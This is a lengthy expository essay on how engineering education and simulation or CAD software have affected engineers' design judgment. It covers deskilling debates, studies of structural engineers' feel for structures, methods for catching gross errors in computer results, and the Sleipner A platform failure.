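Engineering courses became more theoretical before simulation software became common. Engineers who graduated before the mid-1950s mostly had practical courses and no simulation software. Those who graduated between about 1965 and 1980 had theory-heavy courses and little software, and graduates since the mid-1980s have had both. Comparing the first two groups would come close to isolating the effect of the teaching. If Ferguson is right, the second group should already have been worse at noticing gross errors. Nobody seems to have given both groups the same test at the same age. British researchers first tested students' feel for structures in 1977, when few students had software, but they had no results from the 1940s for comparison.

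The effect of the software is harder to isolate. No large group of American engineers ever combined simulation with the old shop and drawing courses, so we can't see how it affects people trained that way. The graduates of the 1940s who took up computers in mid-career come closest, but by then they also had decades of experience.

Evidence from drawing courses suggests that changes in teaching weakened design intuition. When computer graphics reached those courses, *The Impact of Computer Graphics on Instruction in Engineering Graphics* recommended more freehand sketching, based on a survey with 189 responses. It also recommended expanding the subject, where necessary, to the equivalent of 4 credit hours. That was less than the average chemical engineer had taken in 1957, so the proposal would have restored only part of the drawing instruction that schools had already cut.

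The change in teaching and the arrival of software may also have worked together. Once schools had dropped drawing and shop work, students mostly practiced solving equations, which is the part of the job that software does best. An engineer trained in the 1930s who handed the equations to a machine could still have drawn on experience from the foundry, the drawing board and plant tours, but one trained in the 1970s would have given up their main way of getting to know a structure. If the causes did combine this way, the software did more damage because of the teaching that preceded it, and the blame cannot be divided cleanly between the two.

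The newer project-based programs offer a better test than the historical record because their graduates use the same software as everyone else. If they caught more planted errors than graduates of conventional programs, that would point to conventional teaching rather than the software as the cause of weak intuition. The comparison would have to account for the fact that many students who choose a school like Olin probably had hands-on mechanical skills before they arrived.

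## Did computer-aided design take skill away from designers?

Ferguson blames the loss of design intuition on what engineering schools stopped teaching. Other critics in the 1970s blamed employers. They argued that managers use machines to take skilled decisions away from workers, because workers who no longer make those decisions are cheaper and easier to control. Sociologists call the result deskilling, the loss of skill in a worker or a whole occupation when a machine or a new way of dividing the work takes over the skilled part.

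### Who holds the slide rule

Harry Braverman, who had worked as a coppersmith and in the steel industry, traces modern deskilling in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) to the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor and his system of "scientific management." In 1880 Taylor began testing how best to cut metal on a lathe. Machinists relied on experience to balance twelve variables, including cutting speed and tool angles. Taylor spent 26 years on the tests and cut up more than 800,000 pounds of iron and steel. He then put the results on a slide rule that gave the best combination for each step, and he required his machinists to follow instructions based on it.

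Petroski valued the slide rule because it made engineers estimate, but Taylor's slide rule left the machinist nothing to decide because the planners had already worked out the answer.

Under Taylor's system, managers gather what workers know in a planning department and use it to specify each step of the job. Braverman calls this the separation of conception from execution. Taylor wanted to stop machinists from setting the pace of work, which they could do when only they knew how long a cut should take. He also wanted to save money, and wrote that his system would not reach its full potential until cheaper men "of smaller calibre and attainments" ran almost all the machines.

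At first this created work for engineers, since somebody had to do the planning. The United States had about 7,000 engineers in 1880, 136,000 in 1920 and 1.2 million in 1970. Braverman expected that once there were so many engineers, employers would divide up their work too. He gives the example of A. O. Smith, a company that designed a new car-frame plant in the 1950s. Managers rated every engineer, divided the design into pieces and told the group leaders to "put on blinders" about one another's work.

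Braverman thought computers would take this further. By the 1960s a program could design a small electric motor. An engineer filled in a form with the required performance, and the program chose standard parts, calculated the windings and printed a list. Braverman predicted that such methods would replace engineers and draftsmen with data-entry clerks and machine operators, and that fewer and fewer people would understand the design. He based this forecast on technical articles, not on visits to design offices.

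### Cooley in the design office

Unlike Braverman, Mike Cooley had experience of design offices, as a design engineer and trade unionist at Lucas Aerospace, a British maker of aircraft components. In *Computerization Taylor's Latest Disguise* (1980), Cooley argues that the computer was bringing Taylor's methods into creative work such as design. His book *Architect or Bee?* takes its title from Karl Marx, who wrote that even the worst architect differs from the best bee because the architect pictures the building before putting it up.

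Cooley (1987), in *Human Centred Systems*, describes a program called HARNESS that let architects design only by placing a fixed set of building elements along a route through the building, which he compares to playing with Lego. He reports that some architects who had used such systems for two or three years struggled to find ordinary design work because employers assumed they had lost their skill. Cooley heard this from the architects' colleagues at a meeting, and it is evidence of what employers believed rather than of whether the architects had lost skill.

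Cooley thought it was a mistake to separate the routine part of design from the creative part. Many people had expected the machine to do the routine work and leave designers more time for creative work, and the relocation claim similarly gives the calculation to the computer and the judgment to the engineer. Cooley objected that designers move back and forth between figures and judgments, and nobody can say in advance which figure will make them think again. An engineer calculating the snowdrift's effect on the roof beam by hand would see the force at the wall end more than double, and might reconsider the connection there. A careful engineer could also notice that force on a program's printout, so Cooley's point is strongest where the program hides the intermediate figures or produces them faster than anyone can think about them.

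He believed the second problem was already common. His union found that computers raised the rate at which designers had to make decisions by about 1,900 percent in some kinds of mechanical design. He also cited experiments in which an engineer's efficiency at a screen fell by 30 to 40 percent in the first hour and by 70 to 80 percent in the second. Early screens were tiring to look at, which may explain some of that decline.

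### The workers' plan and human-centered systems

Cooley and his colleagues also proposed an alternative. In 1976, when Lucas Aerospace was planning to cut jobs, its shop stewards published their own corporate plan. It listed about 150 products that the workforce could make with its existing skills, including kidney machines and heat pumps. The company rejected the plan. According to a *Book Review* of the 1980 edition of *Architect or Bee?*, the company later dismissed Cooley for taking time off work to promote his views.

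Counterfire points out that the Lucas workers' plan partly contradicts Cooley. He argued that workers under Taylor's methods could not develop the confidence and range of skills needed to play a creative part in society, but the Lucas workers had developed both.

Lowry (2020) credits Cooley with coining the term "human-centred systems" in the book, for technology meant to preserve or enhance people's skills. Cooley's example from engineering is a program by Howard Rosenbrock, an expert on control systems, which keep a machine or process behaving as its operators want. Rosenbrock saw two ways to build such software. Programmers could break the designer's knowledge into a sequence of simple choices, so that someone with less training could do the job, or they could give the designer better tools for using that knowledge. His own program took the second approach. Its displays helped the designer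 judge how stable the system was, how fast it would respond, and what to change if the result was poor.

Cooley describes a similar idea for machinists, who would program a lathe by moving the cutting tool on a screen with a crank or joystick instead of writing code. Large companies and funding bodies showed little interest, which he calls a political judgment. But he doesn't compare the costs of the two methods, and the companies may have had commercial reasons. The European Community did put £3.8 million into a three-year project to design a human-centered manufacturing system. When Cooley wrote in 1987, the project was at an early stage and had no results.

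### What researchers found in the offices

*The Impact of Electronics on the International Economic Setting* (Kaplinsky, 1982) reports on a study for the United Nations Industrial Development Organization, in which Raphael Kaplinsky interviewed 13 suppliers of CAD systems and 24 users. Five of the users were in the United States and the rest in Britain. The findings support Braverman on drafting but not on design. CAD reduced drafting to operating a machine, and managers thought a bad drafter could become a good operator. Designers still needed their design skill, and the software took over tasks that had never required it. One firm had already replaced a quarter of its drafters, and another expected to replace two thirds of its own before 1985.

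CAD tripled output on average, but the gains were uneven. Most users thought a CAD system was seldom faster than a drawing board for an original design. For changes to an existing drawing, it was often more than 20 times faster. Almost all users also valued the greater accuracy of the drawings, which matters for catching mistakes. One firm said its drawings for process plants went through 8 to 12 revisions, and that revising them by hand produced a messy document full of errors.

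Kaplinsky's figures show why expensive machines led to shift work. A cheap drafting system cost about $50,000 over three years, including space and servicing, or about $21,900 a year at 15 percent interest. If one operator does the work of three drafters, the firm saves two salaries, so the system breaks even when a drafter costs about $11,000 a year. A second shift raises the saving to four salaries and lowers the break-even salary to about $5,500. A system at a tenth of the price would break even at about $1,100 on a single shift, and few firms would bother with a second. Cooley was right that there was pressure to work shifts, but it faded as computers became cheap.

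Managers also told Kaplinsky that drafters spent only about 30 percent of their time drawing and much of the rest in discussion, which the managers treated as waste. CAD operators worked faster because they sat alone at a screen that prompted them. But firms that reduced discussion may also have reduced training without noticing. Gainsburg's veterans said they had learned to model by working beside experienced colleagues, and the rocket engineers in Robertson and Radcliffe's study had their best ideas in small meetings.

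*Computer-aided design* (Salzman, 1989) compared the spread of CAD with the number of drafters in the aerospace and car industries. Employment rose as firms adopted more CAD, although many forecasts had predicted that jobs would disappear. This is evidence against mass replacement, though both industries might have been growing for other reasons. It is weak evidence about skill, because a firm can hire more drafters while asking less of each one.

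### Cooley's predictions in two Scottish firms

John Trushell's University of Glasgow thesis, *The Effects of Computer Aided Draughting on Architectural Practice* (1988), was the most direct test of Cooley's claims. Trushell was a quantity surveyor, a specialist who measures and prices building work, and had worked with architects who installed a CAD system. He checked two Scottish practices for fourteen effects that Cooley had predicted.

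| Trushell's verdict | Effects that Cooley predicted |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | shift work and overtime; work organized around the machine; the system's decisions overriding the designer's judgment (to a limited extent); narrower specialization; a faster pace; more stress; knowledge going out of date |
| Denied | deskilling (largely); alienation from the work; design losing touch with the real world; insecurity, especially for older men; growth in union membership and militancy |
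| Mixed | limits on creativity; loss of control over the working environment |

Most of the confirmed effects are on working conditions. Trushell concluded that the changes to architects' daily work disadvantaged them on balance, though the firms gained. Younger men were quicker with the software, but he found no sign that older designers felt insecure, since they had experience to offer.

He rejected Cooley's prediction of deskilling because the architects did nearly all their design work away from the computer and used it mainly for drawing. They lost their manual drafting skills but kept their design skills. When they did design at the screen, the computer's speed left them less time to reflect, and some of the results suffered. His reason may not have lasted, since it weakened as more design moved onto the screen.

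Trushell's study was small, and he had no performance records from before and after CAD. He also showed drafts to his interviewees, who got "crisis" changed to "demands." Kaplinsky's account likewise depends heavily on what managers said. Neither tested whether designers using CAD could still spot a bad design.

### Different results with similar technology

Differences between the two Scottish practices help to explain why researchers disagreed about deskilling. The Edinburgh architects Reiach and Hall used a program that could not draw grids at an angle and made curves out of short straight lines. Its users felt it restricted them. Computer Graphic Design in Glasgow had software that drew difficult shapes well, and its users felt freer than they had at the drawing board.

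The practices also organized the work differently. At Reiach and Hall, the partners and senior staff used the system themselves and spread the knowledge through the office. Computer Graphic Design was a separate company that produced drawings for other firms. Its architects no longer met clients or visited building sites.

Other researchers found that much depended on the firm. O'Connell and Spencer (1991), in *The Coming of CAD and the Changing Culture of the Architect's Practice*, found that some practices treated CAD as a better drafting tool, some used it to communicate with or impress clients, and others used it to involve a building's future users in its design. Simmonds and Senker, in *The implications of CAD for skills and training in electrical engineering*, followed British firms from 1981 to 1988. More than half of British engineering establishments had invested in CAD, but only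 a few larger, more experienced users had made it an integrated business system.

Critics of Braverman have complained that he emphasized deskilling and neglected the new skills workers acquire. Both happened in these offices, often to different people. Drafting became more routine, while designers kept their skill and some technicians at Reiach and Hall took on a wider range of work. Each practice also hired a computer administrator who hoped to write programs but was disappointed, because the firms bought their software ready-made and there was no programming to do.

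### Is the loss avoidable?

Ferguson thinks designers lose judgment when they stop drawing and handling real objects, whatever their employer intends, and his remedy is a different education. Braverman would expect the loss to depend on who controls the work. He says machinery itself does no harm, and that a small group of workers could run an automated factory if they all learned the engineering and shared the routine jobs. One firm could let the engineer who visits the site also build the computer model and question the result, while another with the same software could divide those tasks among three people who never meet. If Braverman is right, engineers in the first firm should keep their judgment, and the second firm could recover lost judgment by reorganizing.

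Cooley only partly agreed. He believed that software reflects the assumptions of the people who commissioned it, so even a firm with good intentions would be constrained by a program like HARNESS. Trushell's study has evidence for both positions. The Edinburgh program had trouble with curves because of a fault in the software, which better management would not have fixed. The Glasgow architects stopped visiting sites because of how the owners had set up the business, and they could have resumed the visits without any change to the software.

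## Have structural engineers lost their feel for how structures behave?

For more than thirty years, the engineer David Brohn asked graduates to sketch how simple structures bend, and most did badly. His tests measure judgment more directly than the studies of design offices did.

Engineers often call the ability to judge how a structure will behave a feel for structures. *Understanding of structural behaviour*, a guide for lecturers from the Institution of Structural Engineers, lists as its first goal that students can sketch the bending moments, shear forces and bent shape of many kinds of structure "without numbers." An engineer who can do this can quickly check a program's output.

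### A frame without numbers

A simple frame can be shaped like a soccer goal, with two columns hinged at their feet and rigidly joined to a beam across the top. Snow on the beam makes it sag in the middle, which tilts its ends. Because the corners are rigid, the tops of the columns tilt too, and the columns bow outward. The columns also resist the tilting, which bends the beam the other way near each corner. At the two points where the bending reverses, the beam doesn't curve and the bending moment is zero.

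Croll (*In defence of brainteasers as teaching aids*, 2018) has students draw this shape and then draw the moments on the face of each member that bulges. For this frame, the moment diagram starts at zero at the foot of one column and widens up the column's outer side. It then runs along the top of the beam, crosses to the underside at the first point of zero moment, crosses back at the second, and runs down the other column.

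If a program shows no moment at the corners, the engineer knows that someone has entered hinges there. Under its even load, without the drift, the 30-foot roof beam would have a moment in the middle of 22,500 foot-pounds with hinged ends and 7,500 with clamped ones. Columns hold the ends more firmly than hinges but less firmly than clamps, so the true moment must lie between those figures.

### What the warnings were about

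Some of the strongest warnings about structural software came from people who had promoted it. William McGuire of Cornell began research on interactive structural programs in the mid-1970s, hoping they would help engineers stay in control of their work. By 1992, he found the amount of misuse "disturbing," as he wrote in *Computers and Steel Design*. Engineers working by hand could choose from only a few kinds of support, he wrote, but a program let them pick any combination with little thought. If the structure was sensitive to that choice, the results could be "numerically consistent but completely unrealistic."

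McGuire concluded that computers put a greater burden on the individual engineer, and that no designer without a good education in structures should use one unsupervised. He didn't want to stop the technology, and he regarded computer misuse as one more side effect of technical progress. The most alarming examples in his experience were bad welds that contributed to serious failures.

In 2002 the Institution of Structural Engineers published guidelines on using computers for calculations. According to the trade magazine ENR, the Institution reasoned that engineers no longer had the pause that hand work provided, so they would have to make a deliberate effort to re-examine their models. The engineer Robert Silman recalls in Architectural Record that when his office first submitted computer calculations, building officials suggested also working prototype calculations by hand to show that the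 answers matched.

More recent warnings concern default settings, the choices a program makes unless the user changes them. The structural engineer Angelina Stasulis writes in STRUCTURE magazine that engineers who select the 2021 building code from a menu are only choosing which versions of certain equations the program uses, though some assume it will apply the whole code. She also gives the example of a column that runs through several stories. The engineer needs to check whether the program treats it as braced at each floor, because doubling a slender column's unbraced length cuts the load at which it buckles to a quarter.

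Stasulis thinks beginners can develop a sense of what is reasonable without waiting years. A new engineer can work out that a column in a ten-story building, supporting a 30-by-30-foot area on each floor, carries 9,000 square feet of floor. The engineer can then check a steel table to see whether a four-inch-square tube could hold it up.

In *Are We Relying Too Much on Computers?*, Huston (2007) suggests that older engineers got their intuition from designing by hand. They guessed the size of each member, then calculated for hours, days or even weeks to check the guess. A bad guess meant starting again, so they learned to guess well. Engineers using software can change the size and get a new answer almost at once.

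Huston's evidence comes from structural engineering examinations he graded. The candidates had at least four years of college and four years of practice. One question asked for the size and sag of a 30-foot girder made of glued layers of timber. The answers for sag ranged from 72 inches to 6 × 10⁻²¹ inches, which is smaller than an atomic nucleus, and the candidates never questioned them. Croll gives about 1/250 of the span as a reasonable limit, or about an inch and a half for this girder.

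In another question, candidates had to judge whether anything was wrong with computer output for a two-story frame. The graders had seven independent ways to check, including a rough estimate of how far the frame would lean sideways. Fewer than 5 percent of more than 400 attempts reached a correct judgment. Guessing yes or no should have been right about half the time, so the graders presumably gave credit only for a sound reason. The result is still striking because the task was close to the one that matters in the office. But Huston reports no scores from earlier generations, and candidates under exam pressure may miss things they would catch at work.

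### Doing and doubting at MIT

While McGuire was writing programs to keep engineers in control, some professors opposed having students use software. In 1983 MIT began Project Athena, a large experiment in using computers to teach undergraduates. *Project Athena at MIT* (Turkle and Schön, 1988) studied its effects in four departments. In each, the faculty had what the paper called a "sacred space," a part of the work they wanted to protect from the computer. Some civil engineers wanted to protect structural analysis because they feared that software would blind engineers to important sources of error and uncertainty. Across the departments, faculty with such worries still routinely accepted the computer as a research tool.

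The sociologist and psychologist Sherry Turkle argues in *Simulation and Its Discontents* (2009) that people who use simulation have to be good at both "doing and doubting." She takes the idea from an MIT architecture professor, who said in 1984 that students could not doubt a simulation properly because learning to operate it took all their effort. He expected doubt to come with professional maturity, but when Turkle returned to the subject twenty years later, she found that it often didn't. In the chapter *What Does Simulation Want?*, she writes that immersion in a simulation makes it hard to doubt.

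In one of her examples, an architect she calls Howard Ramsen checked all the dimensions when he drew a building by hand. When a computer drew it, checking seemed "presumptuous," since the machine worked to hundredths of an inch. On one big project he made an input error that nobody caught. The contractor, who had always checked hand drawings, did not check the computer drawings and poured the foundation to the wrong dimensions.

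Ramsen could still check a drawing but had stopped doing so, a problem that a sketching test would miss. Turkle's evidence comes from interviews and workshops, by the 2000s mostly with architects and scientists, so it can show how experienced people come to trust what they see on a screen but not how many do.

### Thirty years of the same test

Brohn and Cowan (1977) gave several groups of civil engineering students two tests that required them to draw approximate bending moment diagrams for flat structures. They concluded that the average student's ability was "less than should be expected." Brohn also ran a 15-year study using a 20-item test, with graduates joining the Ove Arup Partnership, an engineering consultancy, as the control group.

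May and Johnson (2008), in *The Teaching of Structural Analysis*, report that Brohn had used the same test for more than 30 years, with an average score of around 25 percent. Results had always been poor and had recently declined, though the paper doesn't give the size of the decline.

The low starting point and the later decline need different explanations. Desktop software can't explain why students did poorly in 1977, since few of them had any. They were learning to analyze structures by hand, in courses that put much effort into choosing among several manual methods. If long calculation alone gave people a feel for structures, these students should have done better. Perhaps they hadn't done enough of it. Huston describes years of work in an office, where a bad guess wasted days, and Brohn tested people before they had that experience. Brohn's results therefore count against the idea that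 hand calculation in school was enough, but not against the idea that it worked over a career.

Pocket calculators probably can't explain the 1977 scores either, because sketching a bent frame takes no arithmetic. In September of that year a civil engineer at MIT told Turkle that the place was "going to hell" because students with calculators had lost their sense of scale, which may have been true.

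The later decline is easier to connect with software, because it came as software became universal, but May and Johnson describe other changes in the same period. A larger share of young people went to university. A 2000 report from Britain's Engineering Council found that many applicants to engineering courses were weaker in mathematics, particularly mechanics, than applicants 15 years earlier. Degree courses added management, health and safety, and sustainability, which left less time for structures. Any of these changes could lower scores on a test of bending moments, even without software.

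Results from Arup's recruits could separate some of these causes. If the firm hired equally strong graduates throughout, a decline among them would be hard to blame on wider university entry, though it could still come from school mathematics or shorter structures courses. A decline that was obvious elsewhere might not appear among a selective firm's recruits.

People also disagree about whether this kind of sketching is a good measure. Croll wrote his 2018 article to defend sketching puzzles in *The Structural Engineer* after another engineer, Bill Harvey, called them an "educational disaster." One of the disputed puzzles was a simple rigid frame like the one described earlier. Croll says that people often draw the corners pulled inward because they unconsciously allow for bending that the sketch has exaggerated. This mistake is as much about drawing conventions as about frames, but a strict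 marker might count it as a failure of understanding.

In *Structural behaviour revisited*, Brohn (2021) again lamented how poorly civil engineering graduates understood structures and called on universities to act. There seems to be no published series of scores since 2008 that shows whether the decline continued. The test is still in use. The University of Bath's *Resources & tutorials* page offers two versions from 2012, based on Brohn's work. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Structural Behaviour Quiz* prepares graduates for a certificate in the subject. Its scores would be hard to compare with Brohn's, because people choose to take the quiz and can practise on it repeatedly.

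### What employers want and what schools examine

May and Johnson also surveyed 25 academics, 25 people in industry and 70 students at six universities in the United Kingdom. The academics and industry respondents rated various skills from 0 to 5, first for their value in understanding structures and then for their value in practice.

| Skill | Understanding: academics | Understanding: industry | Practice: academics | Practice: industry |
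|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual design and approximate analysis | 4.82 | 4.85 | 4.91 | 4.95 |
| Knowing patterns of behavior | 4.43 | 4.52 | 4.38 | 4.57 |
| Computer analysis | 3.39 | 3.34 | 4.26 | 4.28 |
| Laboratory work | 3.96 | 3.83 | 2.70 | 2.76 |

The two groups agreed closely. Both ranked approximate analysis highest and thought computer skills much more useful for doing the job than for understanding it. But May and Johnson doubted that degree programs spent much time teaching or assessing the two skills that both groups rated highest for practice. Students who are never examined on sketching have little reason to practice it, which may explain the low scores Brohn found better than any change in technology does.

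Employers said graduates did not appreciate how structures behave, could not model them properly and lacked the experience to predict a result. Graduates had particular trouble with support conditions, as McGuire had warned in 1992. Many employers thought overconfidence in computers led graduates to accept results uncritically. Employers considered detailed software training their own job and did not want universities to provide it. They mainly suggested more hand calculation, especially with approximate models, and more study of real cases.

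These complaints show that new engineers in 2008 lacked judgment their employers wanted, but not that new engineers in 1970 had more of it. Senior people judge beginners against their own current knowledge, and they have usually forgotten how little they knew at 22.

### Can students get the feel from a screen?

May and Johnson suggest using sketching, laboratory work and computer studies, rather than the old calculation exercises, to teach how indeterminate structures behave. They think these methods would teach this more directly and let students explore a wider range of structures. In a typical course, hand analysis of indeterminate structures took up 19 percent of the time spent on structural analysis, more than twice the share given to buckling.

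MacLeod, in *A modern approach to learning for structural analysis*, argues that engineers learn more by questioning a model than by doing calculations, which are conventionally believed to be the source of their insight. To decide whether a model is good enough, an engineer has to understand both the model and the real structure. Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter. An engineer who objects to a result and turns out to be wrong still learns something about the structure by finding out why.

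The MIT study offers some support. Civil engineering students there used a program called GROWLTIGER, which let them draw a frame or truss, load it and see how it deflected. They made many small changes, watched the effects and spoke of "getting a feel" for the structure. Some discovered that removing a part can make a structure stiffer, which surprised them and led to more experiments. Another program, MACAVITY, was designed to correct students' reasoning about simple beams, but they found it boring and reprogrammed it to solve their homework.

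The British students in the 2008 survey were less enthusiastic, rating computer analyses 3.05 out of 5 for building understanding, against 4.14 for problem-solving classes and 3.91 for physical models. But their courses mostly used software for routine sample analyses and design projects, and few would have had much chance to experiment. One student still called computer analysis the best way to understand how structures respond to different loads.

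MacLeod's argument supports the claim that simulation relocates judgment, since it means engineers can learn judgment from the modeling work that computers left to them. He also thinks most engineers don't do this work well, including some senior people in charge of complex projects. If he is right, the opportunity to learn has moved to modeling, but most engineers are not taking it.

Few people have tested the two approaches against each other. *Towards an Improved Teaching of Structural Behaviour* (Caprani, 2010) describes a trial of one version of the newer teaching in Ireland. Third-year students worked with basic structural models, and final-year students learned how commercial software works inside so that they could connect it with their hand calculations. Multiple-choice tests before and after the teaching gave generally inconclusive results, and Caprani found evidence that such questions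 may be a poor way to measure physical reasoning.

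## How do engineers catch a gross error?

Brohn's tests showed whether graduates could picture how a frame bends. An engineer in an office has to decide whether to believe a finished set of results, usually with no hint that anything is wrong. To learn how engineers do this, James Hanson, who teaches civil engineering at the Rose-Hulman Institute of Technology, interviewed 35 structural engineers at nine building design firms for *Quick Methods* (2006). He wanted to find methods he could teach to undergraduates.

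### What 35 engineers remembered

In the interviews described in *A Procedure for Gathering Experience from Practicing Engineers* (Hanson and Brophy, 2006), Hanson asked each engineer to recall the most recent time they had discovered something unreasonable in the results of an analysis or design, and then the most alarming time. The engineers described 67 errors in response. He also asked about common errors and how they would check for them, which added 20 more examples.

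| How engineers found the error | Cases (of 87) |
|---|---|
| Comparing two answers, such as a hand calculation and a program's output | 23 |
| Recognizing something from earlier projects | 22 |
| Discovering it during or after construction | 14 |
| Other methods, many of them procedural | 14 |
| Applying a rule of thumb | 7 |
| Tracing how the load travels to the foundation | 5 |
| Could not remember | 2 |

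Comparison, rules of thumb and load tracing account for 35 of the 87 cases, and Hanson thinks anyone can learn these methods. About a quarter of the cases depended on experience, which he doesn't think a course can teach.

The counts reflect what engineers remember, not how well each method works. Engineers can't recall errors that nobody found, and asking for the most alarming case favors dramatic errors. The categories also changed as Hanson went back over the same interviews. By 2009 he had 106 examples, 34 of them comparisons. *How Structural Engineers Find Errors in Analysis and Design Results* (Hanson, 2020) sorts 145 pieces of information into eight categories.

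Most of the engineers said they found an error at least once a day, but they had trouble explaining how. Hanson asked four of them to spend about 20 hours on a trial design before the interview. They could easily describe the design, but they either struggled to say how they had checked it or admitted that they hadn't. Hanson found several errors while going through the designs with them. Four people are too few to generalize from, but this was the only part of the study that looked at fresh work instead of memories.

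### Short checks on a long calculation

Hanson turned the interviews into ten questions for engineers to ask about their results. Several concern the bent shape and the moment diagram, while others need only simple arithmetic. For example, to check whether the building weighs what they expected, engineers add up all the upward forces at the supports and compare the sum with the weight the structure should carry.

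For the roof beam with the drift, the supports push up with 6,750 and 3,750 pounds. The total, 10,500 pounds, matches 6,000 pounds of ordinary snow plus 4,500 of drift. If the engineer forgot the drift, the program would report a total of 6,000 pounds at the supports, which matches the load in the model. This check reveals the mistake only if the engineer works out the expected weight by thinking about the roof, not by adding up the model's input.

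STRUCTURE magazine (2021) advises doing the rough calculation before running the software. It also warns that programs often multiply loads by safety factors, so the engineer may have to run a separate case without those factors before comparing the totals.

Rules of thumb are quicker still. A steel beam's depth in inches should be roughly half its span in feet, so a 30-foot beam should be about 15 inches deep. A common limit on sag under the changing part of the load is 1/360 of the span, or one inch for this beam.

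The comparison method is easiest to see in an example from Hanson (2006), in *Teaching Students How to Evaluate the Reasonableness of Structural Analysis Results*. Snow has drifted against an air-conditioning unit on a roof, and a 30-foot beam hinged at both ends carries it. From one end to the other, the load is:

- 100 pounds per foot for 10 feet
- 50 pounds per foot for 5 feet
- a drift that falls from 300 to 100 pounds per foot over 10 feet
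- 100 pounds per foot for the last 5 feet

An engineer can make a mistake at any of the several steps in an exact solution. Hanson's students first add up the load, 3,750 pounds, and treat it as spread evenly along the 30-foot beam at 125 pounds per foot. The formula *wL*²/8 then gives 125 × 30² / 8, or about 14,100 foot-pounds. The exact answer is about 16,000, so the shortcut is 12 percent low.

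Students also have to work out in advance whether the shortcut will give too high or too low a figure. The heaviest snow lies near the middle of this beam, where it causes the most bending, and the shortcut moves some of it toward the ends, so it should give too small a moment. If a program reported 13,000 foot-pounds, the student should be suspicious, even though that is close to the shortcut's 14,100, because the true figure has to be higher than 14,100. The moment also can't exceed 3,750 × 30 / 4, or 28,125 foot-pounds, which is what it would be if all 3,750 pounds stood at the middle.

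The same shortcut gives too high an answer for the roof beam beside the taller wall. Spreading its 10,500 pounds evenly gives 39,375 foot-pounds, about 13 percent more than the exact 34,900, because the drift lies against one end and spreading moves it toward the middle. Someone who memorized "the shortcut comes out low" would get this wrong. The arithmetic is easy in both cases, but the engineer has to understand how a beam bends to interpret the answer.

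### Can students learn to do this?

Hanson taught a required ten-week course in structural analysis without these checks in fall 2004 and with them in fall 2005. Both classes had 30 minutes to answer the same six multiple-choice questions. Each question had one reasonable answer and three unreasonable ones, and students had to pick the reasonable answer and justify their choice. Eight practicing engineers took the same test. *Preliminary Results from Teaching Students How to Evaluate the Reasonableness of Results* (Hanson and Brophy, 2009) adds two later classes.

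| Group | People | Picked the reasonable answer | Justified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004, without the checks | 34 | 50% | 49% |
| 2005, with the checks | 48 | 67% | 70% |
| 2006, with the checks | 44 | 66% | 69% |
| 2007, with the checks | 30 | 69% | 69% |
| Practicing engineers | 8 | 92% | 72% |

Blind guessing would give 25 percent, so even the 2004 class had some ability. The large gain in 2005 held for two more years. In those years Hanson also had students guess an answer before calculating and later explain why the guess had been good or bad, but this did not raise scores further. The practicing engineers were much better at picking the right answer than at explaining it, which fits the trouble they had in the interviews.

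The trial has some weaknesses. It compared classes from different years, and nobody assigned students to them at random. The only class without the checks had 34 students. Hanson designed both the course and the test. The later classes saw the same kind of question on their midterm exams and could practice on old ones, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the format. The eight engineers, seven of them with master's degrees, are weak evidence of what practitioners can do.

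In a task closer to office work, Hanson and Brophy gave students another engineer's hand solution or computer model and asked whether the results were reasonable. Among the groups they had analyzed by 2009, 10 of 14 trained students judged the computer results correctly, compared with 8 of 15 untrained students. The trained students did worse on the hand solutions, with 6 of 14 correct compared with 10 of 16. Hanson and Brophy call these results inconclusive, which is fair with groups this small. Only 4 of the 18 students who judged the computer results correctly could say where the error came from.

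In these interviews, all the students used some calculation to check the hand solution, but well under half did so for the computer results, in both the trained and the untrained groups. Most just looked at whether the shape of the diagram seemed right, and the training did not change this habit. It would miss some gross errors, because a diagram can have the right shape even if every number is double the correct value.

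Hanson later reported in *Blinded by the Byte* that the gains had lasted and that, after 14 years of this teaching, students in the required course were almost as good as practitioners at justifying an answer, and students in a more advanced elective were better. His 2022 paper on the course, which has the same title as the 2006 one, opens by claiming that junior engineers increasingly place "blind trust" in computer results. His trial can't show whether that trust has grown, because the first scores date from 2004, when students already used software.

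### Sleipner A

A very short check would have caught the most expensive error in this literature. The base of the Sleipner A gas platform was a cluster of 24 concrete cells, 110 meters high, and four of the cells extended upward as shafts to hold the deck. The small triangular spaces between the cells, called tricells, were open at the top and filled with seawater. On August 23, 1991, the builder, Norwegian Contractors, was lowering the base into a fjord near Stavanger so that the deck could be floated over it. This put the base about 20 meters deeper than it would sit in use.

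A tricell wall cracked, and water poured into one of the shafts faster than the pumps could remove it. All 22 people on board escaped before the base sank 18 minutes later, according to *Resonating Cultures* (Wackers, 2004), which is based on company reports and interviews with the engineers. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) puts the total loss at about $700 million. The Norwegian firm responsible for the design had hired Collins and Vecchio, both University of Toronto professors, to study the failure.

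The wall behaved much like a beam clamped at both ends and loaded by the water. The danger was shear, the force that tends to slide one slice of the wall past the next. Shear is zero in the middle of such a wall and rises steadily to a maximum at each end. The finite element program calculated stresses at points inside each element, so the designers had to work out the shear at the ends from values some distance away. Their mesh was coarse, with only four elements along the wall, some of them skewed.

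*The Sleipner Incident* (2016), from NAFEMS, an association for engineers who use simulation, repeats the analysis on a simplified tricell. With rectangular elements, the values inside the elements are accurate, and extending them in a straight line to the end of the wall gives the right shear. With skewed elements like those in the Sleipner mesh, the value inside the element is already wrong by about 48 percent. Accounts of the real analysis put the underestimate at 43 percent (Wackers), 45 percent (NAFEMS) and 47 percent (a summary of work by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF).

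An engineer can check the shear by hand from only the water pressure and the length of the wall. The wall is symmetrical, so each end carries half the load, as each end of the roof beam does when there is no drift. NAFEMS approximates the real wall as 5 meters long, so each end carries the pressure times 2.5 meters. The wall failed under about 65 meters of water, a pressure of about 640,000 newtons per square meter. The shear was therefore about 1.6 million newtons on each meter of the wall's height, roughly the weight of 160 tonnes. A result 45 percent too low would be about 0.9 million newtons. Even if the assumed length were off by a tenth, an engineer comparing the two figures would see that something was badly wrong. NAFEMS concludes that the designers apparently made no such check.

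The hand check might not have saved the platform, though, because the designers also relied on the 1977 Norwegian concrete code, which greatly overestimated the wall's strength. Collins and colleagues report that the code's rules put the failure at 120 meters of water. The wall needed to withstand 105 meters, or 70 meters with a safety factor of 1.5. An engineer who corrected the shear force but trusted the code could still have approved the wall.

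The two errors also affected which locations engineers checked by hand. The software checked several thousand locations under several hundred combinations of load and picked out the critical ones, which engineers then checked by hand. Because it underestimated the shear and overestimated the strength, it did not list the ends of the tricell walls.

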